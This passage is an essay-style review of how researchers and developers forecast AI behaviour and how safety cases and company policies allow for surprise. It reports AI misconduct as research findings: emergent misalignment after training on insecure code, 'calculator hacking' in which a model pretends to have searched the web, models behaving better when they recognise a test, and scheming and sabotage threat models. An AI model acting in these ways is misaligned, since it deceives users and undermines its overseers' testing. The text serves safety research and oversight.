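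An average can leave out what a user most needs to know, which is when the system is likely to fail. Suppose two self-driving cars perform equally well overall. One fails mainly on winding roads, so its owner can check the map before setting out. Nobody can find a connection between the other car's failures and the road or the weather, so its owner can only use the average to judge the risk of a trip.

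### Experts and the insecure-code result

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to do one bad thing could make it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned models, which means training finished models further on a smaller set of examples. In these examples an assistant wrote code with security flaws, and the resulting models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. "Misaligned" here means acting against what developers or users want, and "emergent" mostly means that nobody had predicted it. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Betley's team found the effect by accident.

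*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts failed to predict the result in a preregistered survey conducted before publication. Turner, Soligo and colleagues describe the result as highly unexpected. The survey is good evidence of surprise because the experts answered before they knew the result, though they might have done better with more time and a model to experiment on.

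Later work has made it less clear what a good forecast would have been. Turner and colleagues built new training sets that produce the effect in models with only 0.5 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion in earlier work. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent misalignment in only two of twelve open models, and finds that the problem is concentrated in very large ones. In most cases, stopping the training early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the improvement on the intended task. The two results may be compatible, because Turner's team designed its training sets to produce the effect.

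Training on harmless data can also make a model misaligned. An experiment in *Position* (2026) used examples that expressed odd but harmless preferences. The model gave misaligned answers in 5.9% of its coherent responses after training on aesthetic preferences and in 4.5% after training on scatological ones. Another group had measured 4.0% after training on bad code.

Misalignment is hard to measure. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that most of a misaligned model's apparent rapid improvement after a few good examples came from differences in answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that models with the same misalignment rate on Betley's eight standard questions can misbehave in different ways. A 2024 forecast that narrow training makes models misbehave broadly would have been right about some models and wrong about others, so a useful forecast has to name the model,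 the training data and the test.

### Forecasts from inside the model

Developers can see a network's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. In 2025, researchers used activations to build "persona vectors". As Li and colleagues describe the method, a developer runs a model once with an instruction to be evil and once with an instruction to be kind, then takes the difference between the activations. This difference is a direction inside the model that represents "evil". Before any training, the developer can measure how strongly a set of examples points in that direction and so estimate how training on them would shift the model's character.

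Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, compared a related kind of forecast with what happened after training. They ran the untrained model on each training example, recorded its activations at the last token, and took the average:

*h* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *h*ᵢ

They then put test questions to the same untrained model while adding this average to its normal activations *a*:

*a*′ = *a* + α*h*

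The number α sets the strength of the push. The model's answers under this push are the forecast of how it would answer after training. For Qwen3-14B, a forecast took about 450 seconds of computing, compared with roughly 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for the training.

People and language models had removed anything from the training examples that seemed related to a particular animal, place or politician, but training Qwen3-14B on what was left still changed which ones it named as its favourites. The table shows how often it named each one.

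| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o's reading of the data detected any of these biases, so access to the internals did help. But the forecast for Reagan was far too low, and the one for New York was in the wrong direction. The results also make the method look better than it is, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of values for α and reported the best result. Nobody could know which value to choose before training.

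Training on insecure code also raised the share of unsafe answers to attack-style prompts, from 40.75% to 45.4%, close to the forecast of 44.85%. However, training on secure code raised it more, to 47.85%. The forecasting method seems to have predicted a general weakening of safety from training on code, not the effect that had surprised the experts.

Li and colleagues come closer to that effect. Before harmful training, they used the model's activations to measure how far a new prompt lies from the average training example. After the training, the model's answers were most evil on prompts close to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. Li and colleagues reported results from the layer with the strongest correlation, which they could identify only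 afterwards, though the pattern held across many layers. The method also ranks prompts within a model that has already gone wrong, which is easier than forecasting whether training will make it go wrong.

Li and colleagues' results are evidence against persona vectors as a general tool. After harmful training, a model's behaviour varied strongly with the distance between the prompt and the training data. They found no such trend when they instructed a model to play an evil character, which suggests that harmful training does more than switch a model to that character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy* reports that models trained on different harmful data converge on the same internal direction. Li and colleagues confirm this for bad medical and financial advice, whose directions had a similarity of 0.77 in one model, where 1 means identical. But the directions for medical advice and insecure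 code were practically unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. A warning sign built from one kind of harmful data may therefore fail to detect misalignment caused by another.

### Before the run or before the discovery

When these researchers write that they can predict misalignment "before training", they mean before a particular training run. They all worked after Betley's team had made the discovery, and they knew which data to examine and what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Their forecasts show that the model contained useful information before the run, but not that anyone would have known how to use it before the discovery.

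Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test of such forecasts in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, using 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind. A forecaster had to give the probability that a given dataset would increase a given misbehaviour in a given model by more than harmless training does. For the final test, they held out the five most capable models and some of the datasets, so the forecaster faced a stronger model and unfamiliar data at the same time.

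The paper's best forecaster combines four measurements: how often a given misbehaviour appeared in earlier runs, how consistently the data encourages it, how broadly the data encourages misbehaviour of any kind, and how often the model already misbehaves. An AI model reads the data and provides the second and third measurements. A simple statistical formula, fitted to earlier runs, turns the four numbers into a probability.

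Each score below is the chance that a forecaster assigns a higher probability of increased misbehaviour to a case where it increased than to one where it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| The target model, forecasting itself | 0.45 |
| Leading AI models, simply asked | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model trained on earlier outcomes | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four measurements | 0.79 |
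| The formula, given the four measurements | 0.80 |

The leading models' training data presumably included the insecure-code result, but the models still did little better than guessing. Given the four measurements, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked cases almost as well as the formula, but its probabilities were poor. It scored 0.206 on a version of the Brier score that counts one of the two outcomes, compared with 0.134 for the formula (lower is better). Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of cases, and forecasting 22% every time would have scored about 0.17.

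A developer planning a similar training run in late 2026 would therefore have a fair chance of a warning that no expert in the 2025 survey had. But the formula was derived from runs in which people already knew what to measure, and researchers had created ten of the datasets solely to provoke the effect. The results of insecure-code training surprised the experts and now seem partly predictable, but nobody has shown that a predictor built without knowledge of the discovery would have foreseen them. Chen and colleagues suggest coming closer to such a test by hiding some kinds of misbehaviour while building the forecaster and checking whether it still gives a warning. Their evidence so far comes only from datasets of 1,000 examples and mainly from multiple-choice answers. When they used the forecasts to clean training data, the benefit in open conversations was unclear.

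### Forecasting rare outputs from a small test

Statisticians usually have a narrower task, which is to forecast whether an existing model will show a specified bad behaviour among far more queries than anyone can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that a model's answers to the same query vary. A query that the model usually refuses may get a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts. They call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, *p*, and estimate it for every query in the test.

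They then look at the most dangerous queries. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst 1 in 100 have a *p* of at least 0.001, and the worst 1 in 1,000 has a *p* of at least 0.01. The forecaster wants the same threshold for the worst 1 in 100,000. Simply multiplying by ten at each step would give a probability of 1, which is implausible. Jones and colleagues instead convert each probability to a score:

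ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

Extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores often rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. When they do, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. In the example, −ln *p* falls from 6.91 to 4.61, a factor of two thirds, and the forecaster applies that factor again for each further tenfold increase.

| Worst query in | −ln *p* | *p* |
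|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 0.046 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 0.13 |

In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The forecast can also be used to estimate the overall risk. Among 100,000 queries, about one would have a *p* of at least 13%, nine more at least 4.6%, another 90 at least 1%, and 900 more at least 0.1%. If users sent each query once, the model would give at least two harmful answers on average. A test that sent each of the original 1,000 queries once could easily have found none.

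The main experiment used questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have missed badly. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the extremes, and underestimates are the more dangerous mistake in a safety case.

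In most of these forecasts, a "harmful" output meant one specific sentence, because its probability takes little compute to calculate. Like other tests, the method assumes that real queries resemble the test queries. Nobody could have used it to predict the insecure-code result, because it needs a finished model and a behaviour that somebody has thought to measure.

### Replaying real conversations

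A developer with records of past use can make test queries more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and the old model's last answer, and had the new model answer instead. They used the share of bad answers to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. Models can recognise ordinary tests, and if they behave better when they do, forecasts from those tests will be too optimistic. Using real conversations reduces this problem. A detector built from GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of ordinary test transcripts as tests, but flagged only 5.4% of real conversations.

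For GPT-5.4, the team at OpenAI forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and fixed the forecasts before looking at the results. They had registered the hypothesis that their simulation would beat a forecast of no change from the previous model. Overall it did not, as GPT-5.4 behaved much like its predecessor in many categories, which made the no-change forecast hard to beat. The simulation was more useful where rates did change, coming closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

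Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation's software and the real product's. The team estimates that without those differences, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. This method, too, is likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

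Outsiders can use the same method with less information. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's recent records with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

### What users expect

Users forecast a model's behaviour whenever they decide what to ask it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from a model's answer to one question to its performance on another. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most random pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate. When people did, the changes followed patterns that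 a small language model could learn.

These patterns fit human experts better than AI. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do advanced calculus but fails at basic calculus. A user who sees the first model struggle with calculus will give it only arithmetic, which it will get right. A user who sees the second solve an advanced problem may trust it with arithmetic, basic calculus and advanced calculus. If the questions are evenly divided among the three, it will get a third of them wrong, although it is the more capable model. Vafa and colleagues found that where mistakes had serious consequences, larger models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because a few good answers had made people overconfident.

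Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, help explain why this happens. The models they studied tended to do better on tasks that people find easy, but there was no range of easy tasks where users could rely on even the larger models.

People also misjudge what a model will choose when there is no correct answer. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, gave 300 people in the United States decisions about money, such as how much to bet or to share with a stranger. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and earned ten cents for each prediction within 10% of its average choice. For every decision, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Individuals also tended to expect the model to choose as they had.

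Participants with more experience of AI were no more accurate. Participants received no feedback, so the study does not show whether practice with corrections would help. A second group of 300 predicted other people's choices and did considerably better. Reasoning from oneself therefore works reasonably well for forecasting people but poorly for forecasting a model.

### AI systems as forecasters of experiments

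Leading AI models did poorly at forecasting misalignment when Chen and colleagues simply asked them, but they have some skill at predicting the results of ordinary machine-learning experiments. For *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to programs for tasks such as predicting taxi fares and recognising dog breeds. They gave five models the program, its score and the proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. They compared these predictions with the actual scores in the 269 usable cases.

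The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted 82% of the time whether the score would rise or fall, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results. More computing power improved its predictions, which accounted for only 35% of the variation when it did the least reasoning before each answer. The share also depended heavily on the subject, ranging from 94% for detecting toxic comments to 39% for dog breeds.

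Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When a score changed by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. But any forecaster with incomplete information will underestimate the largest changes, because it cannot tell beforehand which ideas will do exceptionally well. The paper's figures also imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the actual change averaged only about 0.8, so its predictions were, if anything, slightly too large.

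Some of the remaining error is due to chance. *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well models could predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The researchers also repeated 24 experiments nine times each with new random numbers to measure how much the scores varied by chance. They estimate that even a perfect forecaster would be wrong by at least a fifth of the typical change from one experiment to the next.

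## How safety cases and company policies allow for surprise

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even though forecasts of its abilities and conduct are often wrong. According to Barnett and Thiergart, the safety cases behind these decisions often rely on two premises. The first is that if testers examine a model and it doesn't show an ability, it probably can't do harm with that ability. The second is that in models not yet trained, testers will see weaker forms of a dangerous ability, called precursors, before the ability itself appears.

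The first premise can fail even when testers measure every skill correctly. Suppose an attack takes three skills and a model narrowly fails the test for each. Language models can learn from the text in their prompt, so this one might learn what it lacks during the attack, for instance from a manual that somebody pastes in. Barnett and Thiergart point out that it is hard to predict from the three failed tests whether the model would do so.

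The second premise requires that precursors exist, that testers can measure them, and that the gap between the precursor and the danger is wide enough for the developer to act in time. Tests of today's model cannot measure that gap.

### The forecast inside an alert threshold

Developers usually turn the second premise into a schedule of tests with an alert threshold. Barnett and Thiergart describe each test as covering a stretch of further development, with confidence falling as the developer moves away from the tested model. These stretches have to overlap, or a dangerous model could appear in a gap between them. The first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies explicitly described such a buffer, and OpenAI's relied on one implicitly.

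A schedule like this contains a forecast, even if nobody has written one down. Let *D* be the dangerous score, *A* the alert threshold, *t* the number of months between tests, and *m* the number of months the developer needs to put safeguards in place after an alert. In the worst case, a model scores just under *A* on the day of the test, nobody tests again for *t* months, and the safeguards take another *m*. If development continues throughout, the schedule works only if

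*A* + *r*(*t* + *m*) < *D*

where *r* is the number of points by which scores rise each month. Take an alert threshold of 40% and a danger level of 60%, with six months between tests and two months for safeguards. The inequality then holds only if *r* is below 2.5. Whoever adopts this schedule is predicting that scores will rise by less than 2.5 points a month for the next eight months.

Once somebody states the forecast, others can compare it with experience. The median forecast for Cybench in the survey that Epoch AI analysed implied a rise of 2.25 points a month during 2025. Anyone who trusted that forecast would have approved the schedule. The best score rose by about 3.9 points a month, and at that rate the 20-point margin lasts just over five months. One developer's models may improve more slowly than the industry's best score, but a reviewer can only raise that question if the schedule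 includes the assumed rate.

Testing more often makes *t* smaller, which helps if the gap turns out to be narrower than expected, but not if the precursor and the dangerous ability appear together. Developers also have to choose what triggers a new test. Barnett and Thiergart note that better algorithms and post-training can close the gap without more training compute, so a developer that retested only after a set increase in compute would miss those gains.

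How much a late warning matters depends on the risk. If the concern is human misuse, a thorough test of the finished model can still catch a sudden jump in capability, and the developer can decide not to release it. But Barnett and Thiergart think such a test may come too late for a model that might act against its developer, because training and internal use already carry some of that risk.

### How long a safety case stays valid

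In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The safety case makes an inability argument, which is that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that the developer does not want. DeepMind argues that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. It then uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

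Six people reviewed the safety case, each spending about a day a week on it for three months. They contacted DeepMind only to clarify the top claim beforehand and to invite comments on a draft. Each reviewer first read the case alone and listed concerns, which kept them from simply adopting one another's views. The group then checked the scope and the logic, produced its own description of the system, and worked out four ways the system could cause harm. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment. They tried to show that the system was unsafe to offset the developer's bias towards its own conclusion.

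DeepMind relies on its alert thresholds to cover any model it develops before the next regular test. Barrett and colleagues ask it to state how long the safety case will stay valid and to give reasons for believing that. Their main worry is that DeepMind's own work on its models will make the case out of date. Situational awareness and some of the skills that underlie stealth make a model more useful as a product, so the company has good reason to improve them.

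DeepMind influences what it is forecasting, because it decides what its next model will be trained to do. Knowing those plans should make its forecasts better than an outsider's. An outsider who doesn't know them can't tell how quickly the safety case is going out of date.

Barrett and colleagues therefore want the case to include an argument about which observed behaviour would invalidate it. DeepMind could write, for example, that the case lapses if a model in the same family passes a third of the stealth tests. This commits the developer before the results come in, so nobody can later decide that an awkward result was within expectations. But developers can list only the behaviour they have thought of. A list from 2024 would probably not have included broad misconduct after training on insecure code. A developer could cover some unforeseen behaviour with a general condition, for example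 that the case lapses if any important test result falls outside a range written down beforehand.

A safety case can also be limited to certain kinds of model. Anthropic did this in a 2025 report on the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage the company's work or that of its customers. According to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic argued that its assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope. Unlike a fixed date, this kind of limit can adapt to the speed of development. But somebody still has to predict that no model within the scope will differ from the tested ones in a way that matters.

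External review also takes time. Barrett and colleagues published their review in April 2026, ten months after the date of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, and they leave open whether a faster cycle is possible. If a safety case is valid for six months, a review at that pace would arrive after the case had expired.

### What happens to the remaining doubts

DeepMind listed several defeaters to its own safety case and called them important, but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues take this to mean that the company had accepted the remaining risks, but they found no estimate of those risks and no explanation of why they were acceptable. In their view, a defeater left in the safety case for a critical system should block approval unless somebody has assessed the risk it represents, told the people affected by the decision, and accepted the risk.

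DeepMind's forecast covered only "the near future", with no date, probability or named forecaster. DeepMind could instead have written that its evaluation team saw a 90% chance that no model trained before December would pass the tests. A reviewer could then have asked how often the team's earlier forecasts had come true, and in December anyone could have measured how surprising the results were.

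To judge how strongly the test results supported each claim, the reviewers also considered whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without a dangerous ability fails the tests 95% of the time, while a model with the ability fails them 60% of the time because the testers use poor prompts. A reviewer who started at even odds and then saw a failure should put the chance that the ability is absent at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%. If the testers were so good that only 5% of capable models failed, that chance would be 95%. A safety case that reports a failed test therefore also needs to describe how skilled the testers were, so that readers can judge how strong the evidence is.

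Barrett and colleagues decided against using actual numbers because estimates would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth of a top human on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. Their judgement on awareness followed the same pattern.

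Another weakness was DeepMind's premise that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, which it supported with a short historical analogy. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike losses in Britain alone came to an estimated $2 billion or more.

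Some of these criticisms depend on the safety case's purpose. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing it and for setting out its argument unusually clearly, but they could not tell whether the company had used it to approve a deployment or had written it only as research. They applied the stricter standard for deployment. A research paper has less need for a formal decision to accept the remaining risk, but it still needs to connect its evidence to its claims. Feakins and colleagues, drawing on older safety engineering, had found a similar gap between evidence and claims in the template for cyberattacks.

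### What the European code asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turns several of these ideas into commitments. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers developers of the most capable models. Signatories divide each serious risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. Signatories must justify the estimate and state their assumptions and uncertainties.

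This comes closer than an alert threshold to specifying a predictor. The company has to present the information and method alongside the forecast, although it still chooses who makes the forecast. Readers can later compare the estimate with the date the company reached the tier.

Signatories also have to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, safeguards that people get round, and errors in the assessment. One source of error listed in the code is testing that fails to draw out all of a model's abilities, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo and the buffer overflows. The code also lists the accuracy of similar past assessments as a factor. A company whose earlier forecasts were far off would therefore need a wider margin than one whose forecasts were close.

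The code also calls for open-ended testing, in which testers explore a model without a fixed list of tasks. They look for unexpected behaviour, the limits of the model's abilities and "emergent properties", which seems to mean properties that nobody predicted. This can reveal problems that no one would have listed, but it still depends on the testers' imagination. Barnett and Thiergart argue that people may overlook threats because models learn from far more varied material than any human does, so a model trained on genomes as well as text might identify a biological danger that its testers would miss.

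Finally, signatories must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would stop holding. Barrett and colleagues asked DeepMind for something similar, and both have the same limit, because a company can describe only the conditions it foresees.

Companies sometimes state such conditions as limitations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the company's current models, partly based on experience with earlier ones. It lists as one limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Such a change would make earlier models a poor guide, so the limitation is a defeater for that part of the argument. Stating it helps reviewers see where the argument could fail, but they also need to know how likely the change is.

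### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

The same report became the subject of a dispute about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The pace of research affects every alert threshold, because a margin meant to last a year lasts only six months if progress becomes twice as fast. Barnett and Thiergart had also warned that human evaluators could struggle to keep up with automated research.

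Anthropic argued in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was low, because evidence that appeared after its release showed that Opus 4.6 could not do research unaided in key fields.

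By July, Anthropic had a policy that covered partial automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a model can meet the policy's threshold by being able to replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost. Anthropic can also meet the threshold without such a model, should it "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace at which its models improve, so that one year brings progress that would have taken two at the earlier pace. The earlier pace is the fastest lasting progress Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the increase, and it must seem likely that the trend will lead to still greater acceleration.

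In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. It added that it was less confident of this than before, as the technology news site SiliconANGLE reported. Anthropic was more doubtful in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

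METR read both versions. From the private figures, it calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it judged that the public version had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

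"Less than two" accurately describes 1.97, but it misleads readers about how likely the true figure is to be above two. Suppose a reader of the public version saw a 10% chance that it was, and a reader of the private version saw a 40% chance. If the true figure turned out to be above two, the first reader's surprise would be 3.3 bits and the second's 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

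### How well anyone could measure the acceleration

METR's second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on the same day. Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees, but they did not get to try the unreleased models themselves. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

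The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many tests into one score. Brinsa and Lorica (2026) report in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate changes a good deal with the method.

| METR's analysis for October 2026 | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
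| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times |

The range in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so anyone who took it for the total uncertainty would be too confident. Most of the alternatives in the second row fit the data about equally well. METR's team was more open about its overall judgement, adding that a pace 1.3 times or three times the old one would not have surprised it. This is useful because it shows what the team expected and how far off it thought it could be.

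The size of the increase also depends on the earlier period used for comparison. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. The company's policy calls for a comparison with its fastest lasting progress, so a doubling relative to METR's period is not necessarily a doubling under the policy. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but its estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October was much more tentative.

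Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted version. Part of Cotra's argument is that doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling researchers' speed. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Better methods come from researchers' work and from experiments, which also need computing power. If these two inputs matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of researchers' work, so that work has to speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.

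Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's employees had put their own speed-up at about 12 times in informal polls. The two figures are close, but their agreement is weak evidence because Cotra's depends on a very simple model and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

### Meeting a threshold by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its filings to investors show how its position changed. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day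 earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Letting a forecast trigger a threshold makes sense because by the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is already over, and a company that waits for them will act late. METR had recommended in May that Anthropic report more leading indicators. A forecast that leads to extra precautions also needs less proof than one used to justify going without them. If Anthropic's expectation is wrong, it will have taken some precautions early, whereas a wrong assurance that progress has not doubled would mean taking them too late.

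The weakness is that Anthropic disclosed so little about the forecast. In the filing, Anthropic names itself as the predictor but doesn't specify which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders will therefore be able to see how fast Anthropic's models improve, but not whether the company expected it. Because Anthropic based its decision on what it expected, it also didn't have to settle whether it had already met the threshold in August.

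Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop development. Its policy includes plans to record all critical development work and to use AI to look for dangerous behaviour by staff and AI systems. Anthropic also wants its internal testers to become better at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined. This goal is similar to Barnett and Thiergart's condition for trusting tests against misuse. Anthropic can check its progress by comparing what the two groups find, although the most capable attackers may not report their discoveries to a bug-bounty programme.

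## Whose prediction a safety case should rest on

The same pace of research could surprise Anthropic, METR and outside readers to different degrees, so a developer writing a safety case has to choose whose prediction it should rest on. Hempel and Oppenheim argued that emergence is relative, in which case anyone who calls a behaviour emergent has to say relative to whom. A developer who instead sees emergence as a fact about the system doesn't need a predictor to define it, but still has to choose one for the safety case, because the case contains forecasts whatever people call the behaviour.

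A safety case could rest on the predictions of the team that decides on release, the best method available anywhere, an independent reviewer, the operator or user who has to react when something goes wrong, or an ideal reasoner with unlimited information and computing power. All but the ideal reasoner have a role. The team should make the forecast and take responsibility for it, the best available method should set the standard, and the reviewer should check the result. The safety case also needs separate evidence that the operator or user can react. Courts, risk analysts and sociologists who study accidents have all faced versions of this choice, and their cases show how each predictor can fail when others rely on it alone.

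### The team that decides

A safety case should rest on the team's prediction, because the team won't guard against a harm it doesn't foresee, even if somebody elsewhere foresees it. The team also knows more than outsiders about the model and the company's plans.

But a standard based only on the team's own expectations would reward ignorance. A team that ran few tests could offer its sincere surprise as an excuse, even if a more careful team would have found the behaviour in an afternoon.

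Courts deal with this problem through a test of reasonable foreseeability. In English negligence law and the systems based on it, a careless person generally has to pay only for kinds of harm that a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen. The careless person's own expectation isn't decisive.

Two lawsuits over one fire show that the outcome can depend on how that reasonable person is described. In 1951 a ship called the *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil later caught fire. The Privy Council in London, which heard final appeals from Australia, ruled in 1961 that the ship's operators did not have to pay for a burned wharf because, on the evidence in that case, they could not reasonably have known that such oil would burn on water. The owners of ships damaged in the same fire then sued with different evidence and won in 1966. The Privy Council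 held that a reasonable chief engineer would have recognised a small but real risk of fire and stopped the leak, which would have cost nothing.

A reasonable AI developer is harder to describe than a reasonable ship's engineer, because the field is new and its ordinary standards change quickly. Before 2025, such a developer would probably not have foreseen that training on insecure code could cause broad misbehaviour, since the experts in the survey didn't. A developer who ran the same training today would have much less excuse for failing to foresee it.

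### Testing whether decision-makers understand the case

A team can also approve a safety case that its members don't understand, in which case the forecasts in it are not really theirs. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) that this is becoming more likely, because companies are in a hurry and AI can write documents that look coherent even if nobody has thought them through. They propose that the decision-maker write a statement claiming to understand enough for that particular decision, and support the claim with evidence.

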